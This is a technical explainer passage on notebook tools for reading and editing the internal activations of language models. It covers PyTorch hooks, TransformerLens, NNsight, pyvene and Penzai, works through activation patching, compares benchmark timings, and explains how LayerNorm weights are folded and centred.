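# Notebook tools for inspecting and changing the internals of language models

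## What is inside a language model that a researcher would want to see or change?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes a score for every word or word fragment that might come next, producing many intermediate numbers along the way. Interpretability research tries to work out from those numbers how a model arrives at its output. Its mechanistic branch aims to reverse-engineer the computation, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) argues that this work matters for safety because people keep discovering new capabilities in large models, some of them harmful, years after training. Understanding the mechanism might help researchers explain such problems and perhaps anticipate some of them.

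Researchers do much of this work in interactive notebooks, using software that lets them read or overwrite a model's intermediate numbers while the model is running. The features this software needs depend on which numbers the model computes.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of near-identical layers. The usual teaching example is GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI published in 2019 and that runs on a laptop. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser-based teaching tool that uses GPT-2, partly because GPT-2's architecture resembles that of much later models.

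### One prompt, step by step

Calvin University's teaching notebook *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* runs GPT-2 small on the unfinished sentence "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her". A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The result is a list of ten integers, one for each of the nine words and one for the comma. Both occurrences of "my" become 616.

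The model then replaces each integer with the matching row of its embedding table, which has 50,257 rows and 768 columns. These rows already capture some meaning. The tokens whose vectors best match "aunt", apart from its own capitalised form, are "niece", "grandmother" and "uncle". The model adds a second vector that encodes position, so the two copies of "my" no longer have the same vector. The result is a 10 × 768 array.

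That array is the starting state of the residual stream, which holds a running vector for each token. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. The Calvin notebook retrieves 13 versions of the stream, one from before the first layer and one for each of the 12 layers.

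Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, the only part that moves information between tokens. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 12 attention heads working in parallel. For every token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it. These weights form the head's attention pattern, here a 10 × 10 table with zeros for later tokens. The head also computes a vector of 64 numbers for each token, called the value. It mixes the values according to the weights, expands the result to 768 numbers and adds it to the stream. A researcher may want to look separately at the weights, which determine where a head draws information from, and the values, which determine what it carries over.

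The second part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function, and projects the result back to 768 before adding it to the stream. Researchers usually refer to the 3,072 intermediate values as neurons.

After the twelfth layer, an unembedding matrix turns each token's vector into 50,257 logits, one raw score for each possible next token. All ten positions get a row of logits, but the program uses only the last row to continue the sentence. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that the last position is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The program then picks a token, appends it to the prompt, and repeats the process.

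| Array | Shape for the ten-token prompt | Numbers over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 10 × 768, in 13 versions | 99,840 |
| Attention patterns | 12 × 10 × 10 in each layer | 14,400 |
| Value vectors | 10 × 12 × 64 in each layer | 92,160 |
| MLP neurons | 10 × 3,072 in each layer | 368,640 |
| Logits | 10 × 50,257, once | 502,570 |

Because every component only adds to the stream, the final scores split into separate contributions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this out in a form that, for GPT-2 small, comes to

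$$\text{logits} = \Big(x^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12} a^{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{12} m^{l}\Big)\,W_U$$

where $x^{0}$ is the embedding, $a^{l,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, $m^{l}$ the output of that layer's MLP and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. That makes 157 terms: 144 heads, 12 MLPs and the embedding. The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, so in practice the split takes some care. Still, it is the reason a researcher can sensibly ask how much one head raised the score of one word.

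Larger models have the same kinds of array, only bigger. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers* has 32 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide. Some details have changed since GPT-2. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), modern models typically feed position into the attention calculation instead of adding it to the embedding, and many use an MLP with an extra matrix.

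### Weights, activations and the basic operations

The numbers described so far are either weights or activations. The weights make up the embedding table, the unembedding matrix and the matrices inside each head and MLP. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt. Calvin's notebook counts 124,439,808 weights in GPT-2 small, nearly a third of them in the embedding table, which this model reuses for unembedding. (*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) gives 117 million, and the demonstration notebook for TransformerLens, an interpretability library, gives 80 million, probably because that figure leaves out the embeddings.) The arrays in the table above are activations, which the model computes again on every forward pass (a run from input tokens to scores).

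Weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can study them at any time. Activations exist only while the model runs, and the software normally discards them once they are no longer needed, so a tool that captures them must have code in place during the run. Editing a weight changes the model's behaviour on every later prompt, whereas editing an activation affects a single run.

A researcher can read an activation, which leaves the run unchanged, or intervene on it. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines intervening as running the network until it has computed the activation, stopping to edit or replace the value, and then resuming. Researchers usually do both with a hook, a function that the framework calls when a chosen part of the model runs. Reading takes little compute but gives weaker evidence. A large activation shows that something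 is present, but a later layer may cancel it, as Zhang and colleagues point out. An intervention tests whether the output depends on the activation, though each test requires another forward pass.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means setting an activation to zero, or to its average value, to see what the model then does worse. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Neel Nanda, who wrote the library, ablates one head in the first layer of GPT-2 small on a 33-token passage. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts each actual next token, rises from 3.999 to 5.453. The probability it typically gives to the right token therefore falls from about 1 in 55 to about 1 in 233. That is a large effect for one of the model's 144 heads, but it doesn't show what the head does.

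In activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another, usually between two prompts that differ in one detail, and checks whether the output changes to match the run the activation came from. If it does, that activation carried the detail.

Steering and probing both rest on the idea that properties of the text correspond to directions in the space of activations. In Calvin's notebook, for example, adding the embedding vectors for "his" and "she" and subtracting the one for "he" gives a vector whose best match in the vocabulary is "her". *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence for such directions inside language models, though Nanda's glossary still treats the idea as a hypothesis. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream to push the model's behaviour in a particular direction.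 A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is deceptive. Because a probe doesn't change the activations, its success shows that they contain the information but not whether the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers want this breakdown because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to Zhang and colleagues, the list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the original vector, which would be 12,288 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 small.

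### Why a chat window shows none of this

A person using a commercial chatbot sees only the model's text. The company's servers run the forward pass and discard the activations. A developer who pays for an API, the interface through which other programs send prompts to the model, gets slightly more. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main interface, lists an option to return log probabilities, which are the logits after softmax and a logarithm, for the tokens the model produced and some alternatives. Other optional extras include search results and an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, but no option returns a residual stream or an attention pattern. As of September 2025, the interface described in Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* ignored requests even for log probabilities.

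Log probabilities are useful for measuring how an intervention changed the output, but an API doesn't let researchers make the intervention. Interpretability researchers outside the large companies therefore work mainly on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. TransformerLens came with about 40 of these models when Nanda wrote the demonstration notebook, and by June 2026 it could load more than 9,000.

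### What a notebook is

A notebook is a document that combines runnable code with its results. According to the documentation of Jupyter, the most widely used notebook software, a notebook is a sequence of cells. Some cells hold code and others hold explanatory text. The output of a code cell, such as a number, table or plot, appears directly beneath it. A separate process called the kernel runs the code and sends the results back to the document, which stores them with the code.

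The kernel keeps running between cells, and according to the Jupyter Notebook Beginner Guide's *What is the Jupyter Notebook?*, it does not release its memory until someone shuts it down. This is most of the appeal for someone studying a language model. In Calvin's notebook, the second cell loads GPT-2, and some twenty later cells query the same copy. An ordinary script would have to load the model again each time the researcher thought of something new to try.

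Researchers think of something new constantly. A tutorial on the Alignment Forum, *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, gives a fair picture of the rhythm. Its author gives GPT-2 small the prompt "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex" and finds that "Hart" is the fourth most likely continuation, well ahead of any other name. So where does the model keep the surname? Patching shows the information moving to the final token mostly around layer 10, but smeared over several layers. The author then switches to a two-layer model in which the picture is cleaner, tests its heads one at a time, and finally looks at the attention patterns of the few that mattered. Each step takes a few lines of code, and the author could not have written the third before seeing the result of the second. (Running cells in whatever order suits the moment has its own hazards for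 anyone who later wants to repeat the result.)

### What the work demands of a tool

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an internal tool at Anthropic and what the company's researchers needed from it. They wanted to examine individual activations in any layer, modify or ablate individual components, and do both on the largest models the company trained. The first two requirements rule out most software for running language models, which is designed only to output text. Researchers also cannot know in advance which activation will matter, so a tool that exposes only the residual stream is inadequate when they need to study a single attention head.

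Speed matters because each question leads to the next. Nanda's stated aim for TransformerLens was to keep the time between having an idea and seeing the result as short as possible. Elhage and colleagues borrowed the measure "time to first plot" from users of the programming language Julia, and found that much of the wait came from loading the model. The number of runs also grows with the length of the prompt. Patching the residual stream at every layer and position takes 120 forward passes for the ten-token prompt, and would take 12,000 for a thousand-token prompt.

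Researchers also need to be able to trust their results, but mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. According to a comment in the library's source code, in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, keeping track of indexes and dimensions is the biggest source of bugs. Value vectors are indexed by token position and then head, while attention patterns are indexed by head and then positions, and confusing the two orders may still produce a plausible result. The ablation example above contains a harmless mistake of this kind. The notebook's text says that head 7 will be removed, but the code removes the head with index 8, and a reader couldn't tell this from the printed loss.

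Larger models are harder to inspect and change. GPT-2 small takes up about half a gigabyte at four bytes per weight, so the model, the kernel and the researcher's code all fit on one machine. A model with a trillion weights needs about two terabytes even at two bytes per weight. It has to be spread over many GPUs, often in several computers, so a single activation may be split across machines other than the one running the notebook.

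## How does a researcher's code get inside a running model?

A model small enough for one machine can run in the same process as the notebook's code, which gives that code direct access to the model's activations. But a single line of the notebook runs the whole forward pass, and most of the activations are discarded before the next line starts. The researcher's code therefore has to run during the forward pass, and interpretability libraries differ mainly in how they let researchers insert it there.

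### Hooks in plain PyTorch

Most open-weight models run in PyTorch, a Python framework that builds a network out of nested modules. A layer is a module, and so are the MLP inside it and each matrix inside the MLP. Whenever a program calls a module, PyTorch checks for hooks registered on it. Pre-hooks run before the module's computation and receive its inputs. Forward hooks run afterwards and receive both the inputs and the output. If a hook returns a value, PyTorch passes that value on in place of the original. If it returns nothing, PyTorch passes on the original array, including any edits the hook made to it.

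Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give a compact example. They take Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, and the prompt "The truth is the". Setting three MLP neurons to 10 makes the model continue with "lie" instead of "truth". With hooks, the intervention looks roughly like this:

```python
def set_neurons(module, inputs):
    inputs[0][:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10

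matrix = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
handle = matrix.register_forward_pre_hook(set_neurons)
output = model(**tokens)
handle.remove()
```

The matrix called `down_proj` shrinks the MLP's 14,336 neurons back to the width of the residual stream, so its input is the neurons' activations. `layers[16]` is the seventeenth layer because Python counts from zero. The function `set_neurons` has no effect until the call to `register_forward_pre_hook` attaches it to the matrix and returns a handle. When the model runs, PyTorch calls the function just before the matrix multiplication. The square brackets select the three neurons at the last token of every prompt in the batch. The final line detaches the hook, which would otherwise set the neurons to 10 on every later run.

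The example shows the mechanics well, but one prompt is weak evidence about what the neurons do. Forcing any three neurons to a large value might disturb the model, so a researcher who wanted to claim that these three track falsehood would need to test other prompts and compare the results with those from randomly chosen neurons.

Reading an activation works the same way, except that the function copies the module's output into a variable defined outside it. Plain hooks become tedious here because code that acts during the run appears above the line that starts it, values can leave the function only through shared variables, and an experiment on twenty modules requires registering and removing twenty hooks. Several small libraries handle this bookkeeping. Baukit, which David Bau released in 2022, is a set of utilities for tracing and editing activations in a local model. TDHook, which reached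 version 0.3.0 in September 2026, wraps the model for one block of code, installing the hooks at the start and removing them at the end.

PyTorch calls hooks only at a module's inputs and outputs, so a hook can't directly reach values that stay inside the module. An attention pattern, for instance, often exists only as a temporary variable in the attention module's code. According to the documentation of graphpatch, another patching library, reaching such values with hooks alone requires rewriting the model by hand.

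### Named hook points and a cache

TransformerLens deals with this by adding modules that do no computation. Each is a hook point, which returns its input unchanged and exists only so that a hook has a place to attach. Wherever the library's developers expected someone to want a number, they put a hook point and gave it a name. A researcher can then ask for everything at once:

```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("The truth is the")
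pattern = cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern"]
```

The first line runs the model with a recording hook on every hook point and returns the logits and a dictionary of activations. The second looks up the first layer's attention patterns in that dictionary. Layer numbers start at 0, so the same entry for the sixth layer begins with `blocks.5`. In version 3 of TransformerLens, the preferred name for the residual stream entering the first layer is `blocks.0.hook_in`, but the older `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` still works and returns the same array.

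The companion method for interventions, `run_with_hooks`, takes a prompt and a list of pairs, each containing a hook-point name and a function. It attaches the functions, runs the model, and then removes the functions. In Nanda's ablation of one head, described earlier, the function received the layer's value vectors and set that head's slice to zero.

The cache suits exploration because the researcher can run the model first and decide afterwards what to look at, but it uses a lot of memory. Attention patterns grow with the square of the prompt's length, and for a 1,000-token prompt GPT-2 small produces 144 million attention weights. At four bytes each, they take up 576 megabytes, more than the model's own weights, so `run_with_cache` accepts a filter that limits which activations it stores.

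A researcher who needs a value from a place without a hook point has to modify the model's code or use another tool. The design also limits the library to transformer language models, since the names only fit models with blocks, attention heads and a residual stream.

### Writing code against values that do not exist yet

NNsight comes from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research computing project that the US National Science Foundation funds. It works on any PyTorch network, and its users register no hooks themselves. The "truth" and "lie" experiment becomes:

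```python
with lm.trace("The truth is the"):
    lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    output = lm.output.save()
```

A Python `with` block lets a library run its own code when the program enters and leaves the block. The code inside this one runs from top to bottom in the same order as the model's computation, so the change to the neurons at layer 16 comes before the output. Calling `.save()` keeps a value available after the block ends, and NNsight discards the rest.

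Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues count six lines for the hook version of the intervention and three for the trace. But when Python reaches the line in the trace that sets the neurons, the model has not started running, so there are no neurons to set. NNsight has used two quite different solutions to this problem.

### The intervention graph

In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NNsight redefined ordinary operations within the block, including all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations on arrays, so that each one added a node to a graph instead of computing a result immediately. The researcher's variables held placeholders, called proxies. When the block ended, NNsight ran the model and carried out the recorded operations at the right points in the run.

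The paper defines this precisely. A model's computation is a directed graph with two types of node: variable nodes, which are values, and apply nodes, which are operations (in NNsight, PyTorch modules). The experiment is a second graph of the same form. Two types of edge connect them:

- A getter edge runs from a value in the model to an operation in the experiment.
- A setter edge runs from a value in the experiment back to an operation in the model.

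In the example, one getter takes the neuron vector out of the model. The researcher's code sets three of the vector's entries to 10 and returns it to `down_proj` through a setter. At the end, another getter takes out the logits so that the researcher can save them.

One condition limits what a researcher may connect. Write a getter as $(v_i, a'_j)$ and a setter as $(v'_k, a_l)$, where the marked letters belong to the experiment and the unmarked ones to the model. The graph is valid only if there is no directed path

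$$a_l \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow v_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad v'_k \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow a'_j$$

The combined graph of the model and the researcher's code must not contain cycles. Suppose someone reads the output of layer 10 and writes it into layer 5 of the same run. Layer 10's output depends on layer 5, which would now depend on layer 10, so the program could compute neither first. Copying layer 10's output from one run into layer 5 of another works because the two runs are separate computations.

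The paper states the condition for every getter and every setter, but it makes sense only within each connected piece of an experiment, where the value written is computed from the value read. If the condition applied across a whole experiment, the paper's own example would fail, since it writes at layer 16 and then reads logits that depend on layer 16.

Storing an experiment as a graph lets a researcher save it to a file, keep it under version control, or send it to another computer that holds a larger model. Sending experiments to other computers was the main reason for the design. NNsight could also check an experiment before running it by using fake tensors, which have a shape and a data type but no numbers. This check would reveal mismatched dimensions without a forward pass.

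The drawback was that the code only looked like ordinary Python. A proxy has no value, so an `if` statement could not test one and `print` could not display its numbers. Earlier nnsight documentation lists replacements, including special contexts for conditions and loops and a command for logging inside a trace. Researchers had to learn these, and errors appeared when the library executed the graph rather than at the line that caused them.

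### From a graph to running code

NNsight dropped the proxies in version 0.5. NDIF announced a prerelease on 20 June 2025, promising easier debugging and the ability to run any code inside a trace. The full version followed by 29 September 2025, when version 0.5.6 was already out, according to the release list that contains NDIF's *NNsight v0.5.14 Release Notes* (2026). Version 0.8.4, from 23 November 2026, works on the same principle. According to NDIF's *nnsight* page for that version, users write the steps of an intervention in the order they happen, and the library runs them interleaved with the real forward pass.

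NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, written for version 0.5 and later, describes how the interleaving works. On entering the block, NNsight copies the block's source code, exits the block before any of it runs, and compiles the copy. It then runs the compiled code in a second thread, a separate strand of execution within the same program. That thread runs until it needs a module's input or output, then pauses. The main thread runs the model as far as that module, where an ordinary PyTorch hook passes the array to the second thread. The main thread pauses while the researcher's code reads or changes the numbers. When that code needs a value from further along in the model, or finishes, the model resumes. Only one thread runs at a time, so the two can't interfere with each other.

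The current design still depends on hooks, but the researcher no longer writes them, and the values inside the block are real arrays. `print` therefore shows actual numbers, and `breakpoint()` pauses the program in the middle of a forward pass and opens Python's debugger. `if` and `for` work as usual, so an experiment can change an activation only when it exceeds some threshold. If the code tries to access a nonexistent layer, such as layer 100 of GPT-2 small, Python reports an `IndexError` at the line the researcher wrote. NNsight has to map the error back to the original file because the line runs as part of a compiled copy in another thread.

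In the new design, code must read values in the order the model computes them, because a running thread can only move forward with the model. A graph doesn't have this restriction. It records which values depend on which, so the order of independent statements doesn't matter. If a thread reads layer 5 and then tries to read layer 2, the value is gone because the model has already passed that layer. According to NDIF's *nnsight* page for version 0.6.2, the library reports this as an `OutOfOrderError`. The order reverses for gradients, which measure how much a result would change if an activation changed slightly. PyTorch computes them from the output backwards, so code must read the gradient at layer 10 before the one at layer 5.

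Some mistakes produce no error. If a researcher saves a layer's output, sets it to zero in place, and saves it again, the "before" and "after" copies will match because both names refer to the same array. Cloning the array first prevents this. Another mistake can occur when the model generates several tokens, with one forward pass for each. NNsight offers a loop over these passes, but a loop with no upper limit keeps waiting for another pass after the last one. The library then prints a warning and skips any code after the loop.

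A third trap comes from changes between versions. On the 0.6.2 page, a GPT-2 layer returns a tuple, a short list whose first item is the residual stream, so the examples write `output[0]`. On the 0.8.4 page, the layer returns the residual stream directly as an array, so `output[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch. Setting it to zero has the same effect as before if the batch contains one prompt, but in a batch of thirty-two it changes only the first.

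NNsight can also reach values inside a module. Its `.source` feature rewrites the module's code so that a researcher can read or replace the input and output of each operation. Graphpatch's documentation is out of date in listing NNsight as limited to modules' inputs and outputs.

### Declared interventions and editable models

In the styles described so far, the researcher writes code that runs during the forward pass. With pyvene (Wu and colleagues, 2024), the researcher instead specifies where in the model to intervene and what type of change to make, and the library attaches the hooks. A description can be as specific as one attention head, and according to graphpatch's documentation, pyvene can save descriptions in a file format meant for reproducible experiments. This is convenient for standard interventions that someone will repeat many times, but less natural for an experiment that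 the researcher is still working out line by line. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that pyvene can run on top of NNsight, so the two approaches are compatible.

Penzai (Johnson, 2024), from Google DeepMind, is built for a different framework, JAX. JAX is designed for functions without side effects and arrays that never change once created, so a hook that overwrites a number is a poor fit. Penzai treats the model as a data structure that a researcher can print, search and edit. To intervene, the researcher makes a copy of the model with an extra piece inserted at the chosen place and runs the copy, leaving the original unchanged. NNsight's developers considered something similar before settling on `with` blocks, according to a post on PyTorch's developer forum, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*.

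### A patching experiment from start to finish

Activation patching both reads and writes activations, so it is a good test of any of these interfaces. Suppose a researcher wants to find where GPT-2 small carries information about which landmark a sentence mentions. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of". The measure is the logit difference at the last token, which is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a logit difference of $d$ means the model gives "Paris" $e^{d}$ times the probability of "Rome". The values below are made up to show the arithmetic.

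The experiment takes three runs. The researcher first runs the clean prompt and saves the residual stream at the last token after the sixth layer. The logit difference is 3.0, which makes "Paris" about 20 times as likely as "Rome". The corrupted prompt gives −2.0, which makes "Rome" about 7 times as likely as "Paris". The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, replacing its vector at the same layer and token with the saved one. This gives a difference of 1.0, which makes "Paris" 2.7 times as likely as "Rome".

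Recovery expresses this as a share of the distance between the two original runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1.0 - (-2.0)}{3.0 - (-2.0)} = 0.6$$

A value of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it completely restored the clean result. Values can also be below 0 or above 1. If the clean and corrupted scores are close together, the denominator is small and the measure becomes erratic, so the prompts need to produce clearly different answers.

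In TransformerLens, the researcher would use `run_with_cache` for the first run and `run_with_hooks` for the last. In NNsight, both prompts can go into a single trace, each with its own section of code and its own thread. The code for the corrupted prompt needs a vector that the code for the clean prompt must first read at the same layer. In NDIF's guide, users add a barrier, where each thread waits for the other. Without it, Python raises a `NameError` because the saved vector doesn't exist yet.

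A high recovery shows that this vector, placed in an otherwise corrupted run, is enough to move the answer most of the way back. The vector also includes everything that earlier layers added, so a high recovery doesn't show that the sixth layer is where the model works out the city. Patching the last token after the twelfth layer always gives a recovery of exactly 1, whatever that layer does, because the logits at that position depend on nothing else. To find out which parts of the model contribute, researchers patch the output of one head or MLP at a time, or look for the layer at which recovery jumps.

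A high value also doesn't show that the model needs the vector, because the same information may travel by another route. The reverse experiment tests this by putting the corrupted vector into the clean run. If the model still answers correctly, it has a second source for the information.

The choice of prompts and measure also limits the conclusion. The answer to both prompts is a city, so the parts of the model that detect this do the same thing in both runs, and patching them has no effect, however important they are. A logit difference compares only two words. A recovery of 0.6 could come from "Paris" rising or from "Rome" falling, and "London" might have overtaken both. Printing the top few predictions from the patched run takes one more line of code and shows whether another word has overtaken them.

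### Does the choice of tool affect speed?

In the January 2025 version of their paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four libraries patching activations in GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights), Gemma-7B (8.5 billion) and Llama-3.1-8B. They used a batch of 32 prompts that test whether a model can work out which of two people a sentence refers to. They ran the tests on one machine with four Nvidia H100 GPUs and a 24-core Intel processor. Times are in seconds.

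| Library | Load GPT2-XL | Load Gemma-7B | Load Llama-3.1-8B | Patch GPT2-XL | Patch Gemma-7B | Patch Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| NNsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

On the two larger models, the patching times differ by less than 10 per cent, as one would expect if nearly all the time goes on the model's own arithmetic, which is much the same with any tool. At about a third of a second per patch, testing all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B at 15 token positions would take under three minutes with any of the four. The paper concludes that researchers with a machine to themselves should choose a library for its features, ease of use and fit with their existing code.

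TransformerLens took roughly three times as long as the other tools to load models. The paper attributes this to the library converting each model's weights into a standard format. TransformerLens was also nearly three times slower at patching GPT2-XL, which the paper doesn't discuss.

The software has changed since these figures were measured. TransformerLens 3 no longer processes the weights by default, which removes the likely cause of the slow loading. NNsight has replaced the graph with threads, and in December 2025 NDIF reported further speed improvements to the interleaving. TDHook's developers maintain a benchmark suite that checks the library's results against those of reference libraries before recording time and memory, which is sensible because a fast tool can easily return the wrong array.

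According to NDIF's guide, each trace in the threaded version of NNsight has a fixed overhead of about 0.3 milliseconds, plus between 0.03 and 0.2 milliseconds for each value the code reads. This is negligible for a patch that takes 335 milliseconds, but it matters more for small models and for loops that open more traces than they need. Reading the twelve layers of GPT-2 small takes about 6 milliseconds in twelve separate traces and about 0.7 milliseconds in a single trace, partly because the model runs once instead of twelve times.

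## How can one notebook serve many models, and are its numbers the real model's?

A finding from one model may not hold in another, so researchers often want to run the same notebook on several. Most of them load open-weight models through Transformers, a Python library from the company Hugging Face that contains PyTorch code for a large number of model designs, or architectures. Each architecture has its own code and its own names for its parts. Some of the differences appear in TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification*:

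| Part of the model | GPT-2 | Llama | TransformerLens 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack of layers | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` | `blocks` |
| Attention | `attn` | `self_attn` | `attn` |
| Queries, keys and values | `c_attn` | `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` | `q`, `k`, `v` |
| Last matrix of the MLP | `c_proj` | `down_proj` | `out` |
| Final normalisation | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` | `ln_final` |
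| Unembedding | `lm_head` | `lm_head` | `unembed` |

Analysis code written for GPT-2 fails on Llama at the first line that mentions a layer. The third row shows a difference in structure as well as naming. An attention head computes its attention weights from vectors called queries and keys. GPT-2 produces the queries, keys and values with a single matrix, whereas Llama uses three. A tool that offers "the values" in both models therefore has to extract them from GPT-2's combined array.

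*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes two established ways to make one notebook work with many models. TransformerLens 1 and 2 rewrote every architecture in one common form, so the same analysis code ran on all of them, but someone had to do the rewriting and could introduce errors. NNsight runs the model's original code, so its numbers are the model's own, but users have to handle each model's names and formats.

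### The price of rewriting

In TransformerLens 1 and 2, a single class, `HookedTransformer`, contained the library's own implementation of a transformer. Loading a model meant copying its weights into that class, and a new architecture often needed new code first. The library covered roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out, according to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026). Jonah Larson, who became the library's main maintainer in February 2026, calls adding models the biggest pain point of those versions. Requests for specific models kept accumulating.

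The rewritten models also differed from the originals in places. TransformerLens' *Releases* describes version 2.9.0 as bringing a number of models closer to their behaviour in Transformers. One of its fixes was for strange output from BLOOM models when the library reused stored keys and values during generation. The notes for version 2.15.1 list a correction to the code that feeds position into Llama's attention. A researcher using an affected version could have mistaken the effects of a bug for the original model's behaviour.

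### Folding the normalisation weights

Until version 3, TransformerLens also changed the weights as it loaded them. It did this on purpose, to make the model easier to analyse without changing its predictions. Most of the changes involve layer normalisation (LayerNorm), the rescaling step that GPT-2 applies every time an attention layer or MLP reads from the residual stream. For a vector $x$, it computes

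$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{mean}\big((x-\text{mean}(x))^2\big)}}, \qquad y = g \odot \hat{x} + b$$

where $g$ and $b$ are learned weights and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The next step is always a matrix $W$ with a bias $c$, so the two sets of weights can merge:

$$W(g \odot \hat{x} + b) + c = \big(W\,\text{diag}(g)\big)\hat{x} + (Wb + c)$$

This is folding. Take a residual stream with only two numbers, $x = (5, 1)$. Its mean is 3, so subtracting the mean gives $(2, -2)$, and dividing by 2 gives $\hat{x} = (1, -1)$. Let

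$$g = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad b = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad W = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad c = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The original model computes $g \odot \hat{x} + b = (3, -0.5)$. Multiplying by $W$ gives $(2, 7)$, and adding $c$ gives $(2, 8)$. The folded model has the matrix and bias

$$W\,\text{diag}(g) = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\6&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Wb + c = \begin{pmatrix}1\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

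The matrix turns $\hat{x}$ into $(1, 4)$, and adding the bias again gives $(2, 8)$.

Folding can't remove the division, because that step isn't linear. *Further comments*, a set of technical notes in TransformerLens, suggests that researchers can mostly treat the divisor as a constant, because it scales the whole stream at a token equally. The notes advise more care with a component that contributes much of the stream vector's length, since changing that component also changes the divisor.

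### Centring, and why it fails under RMSNorm

LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to every entry of the stream does not change what a layer reads. The vector $(105, 101)$ has mean 103 and becomes $(2, -2)$, just as $(5, 1)$ does. TransformerLens therefore adjusted every matrix that writes to the stream so that its output has mean zero. In the example, the stream would contain $(2, -2)$ instead of $(5, 1)$, and the next layer would compute the same result.

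The matrices that read from the stream can be changed in a similar way. The entries of $\hat{x}$ add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from every entry in a row of the folded matrix doesn't change the output. Subtracting each row's mean turns $(2, 1)$ and $(6, 2)$ into $(0.5, -0.5)$ and $(2, -2)$. Their dot products with $(1, -1)$ are still 1 and 4.

Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction:

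$$y = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(x^2)}}$$

With RMSNorm, the mean affects the output. RMSNorm divides $(5, 1)$ by about 3.61, which gives $(1.39, 0.28)$ before multiplication by $g$. It divides the centred vector $(2, -2)$ by 2, which gives $(1, -1)$, so centring would change the model. Folding $g$ into the next matrix still works, but users should switch off the centring and the bias folding for models that use RMSNorm, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*.

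TransformerLens also centred the unembedding matrix, so that the logits for each token average zero across the vocabulary. Adding a constant $k$ to every logit has no effect on the probabilities because it cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + k}} = \frac{e^k e^{z_i}}{e^k \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The constant also cancels in a logit difference such as "Paris" minus "Rome", the measure used in the patching experiment above, although the individual logits change. The argument also depends on the softmax being applied directly to the logits. Gemma 2 first squashes its logits with a tanh function, so a shared constant does change its probabilities.

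The last default change concerned the bias that each attention head adds to its values. A head's attention weights always sum to 1, so this bias adds the same vector to the head's output whatever the prompt. TransformerLens moved these constant vectors into a single bias for the whole attention layer.

### When a researcher wants the changed weights

All four changes preserve the model's predictions, apart from rounding, when its architecture meets the conditions above. They don't preserve the activations that a researcher reads:

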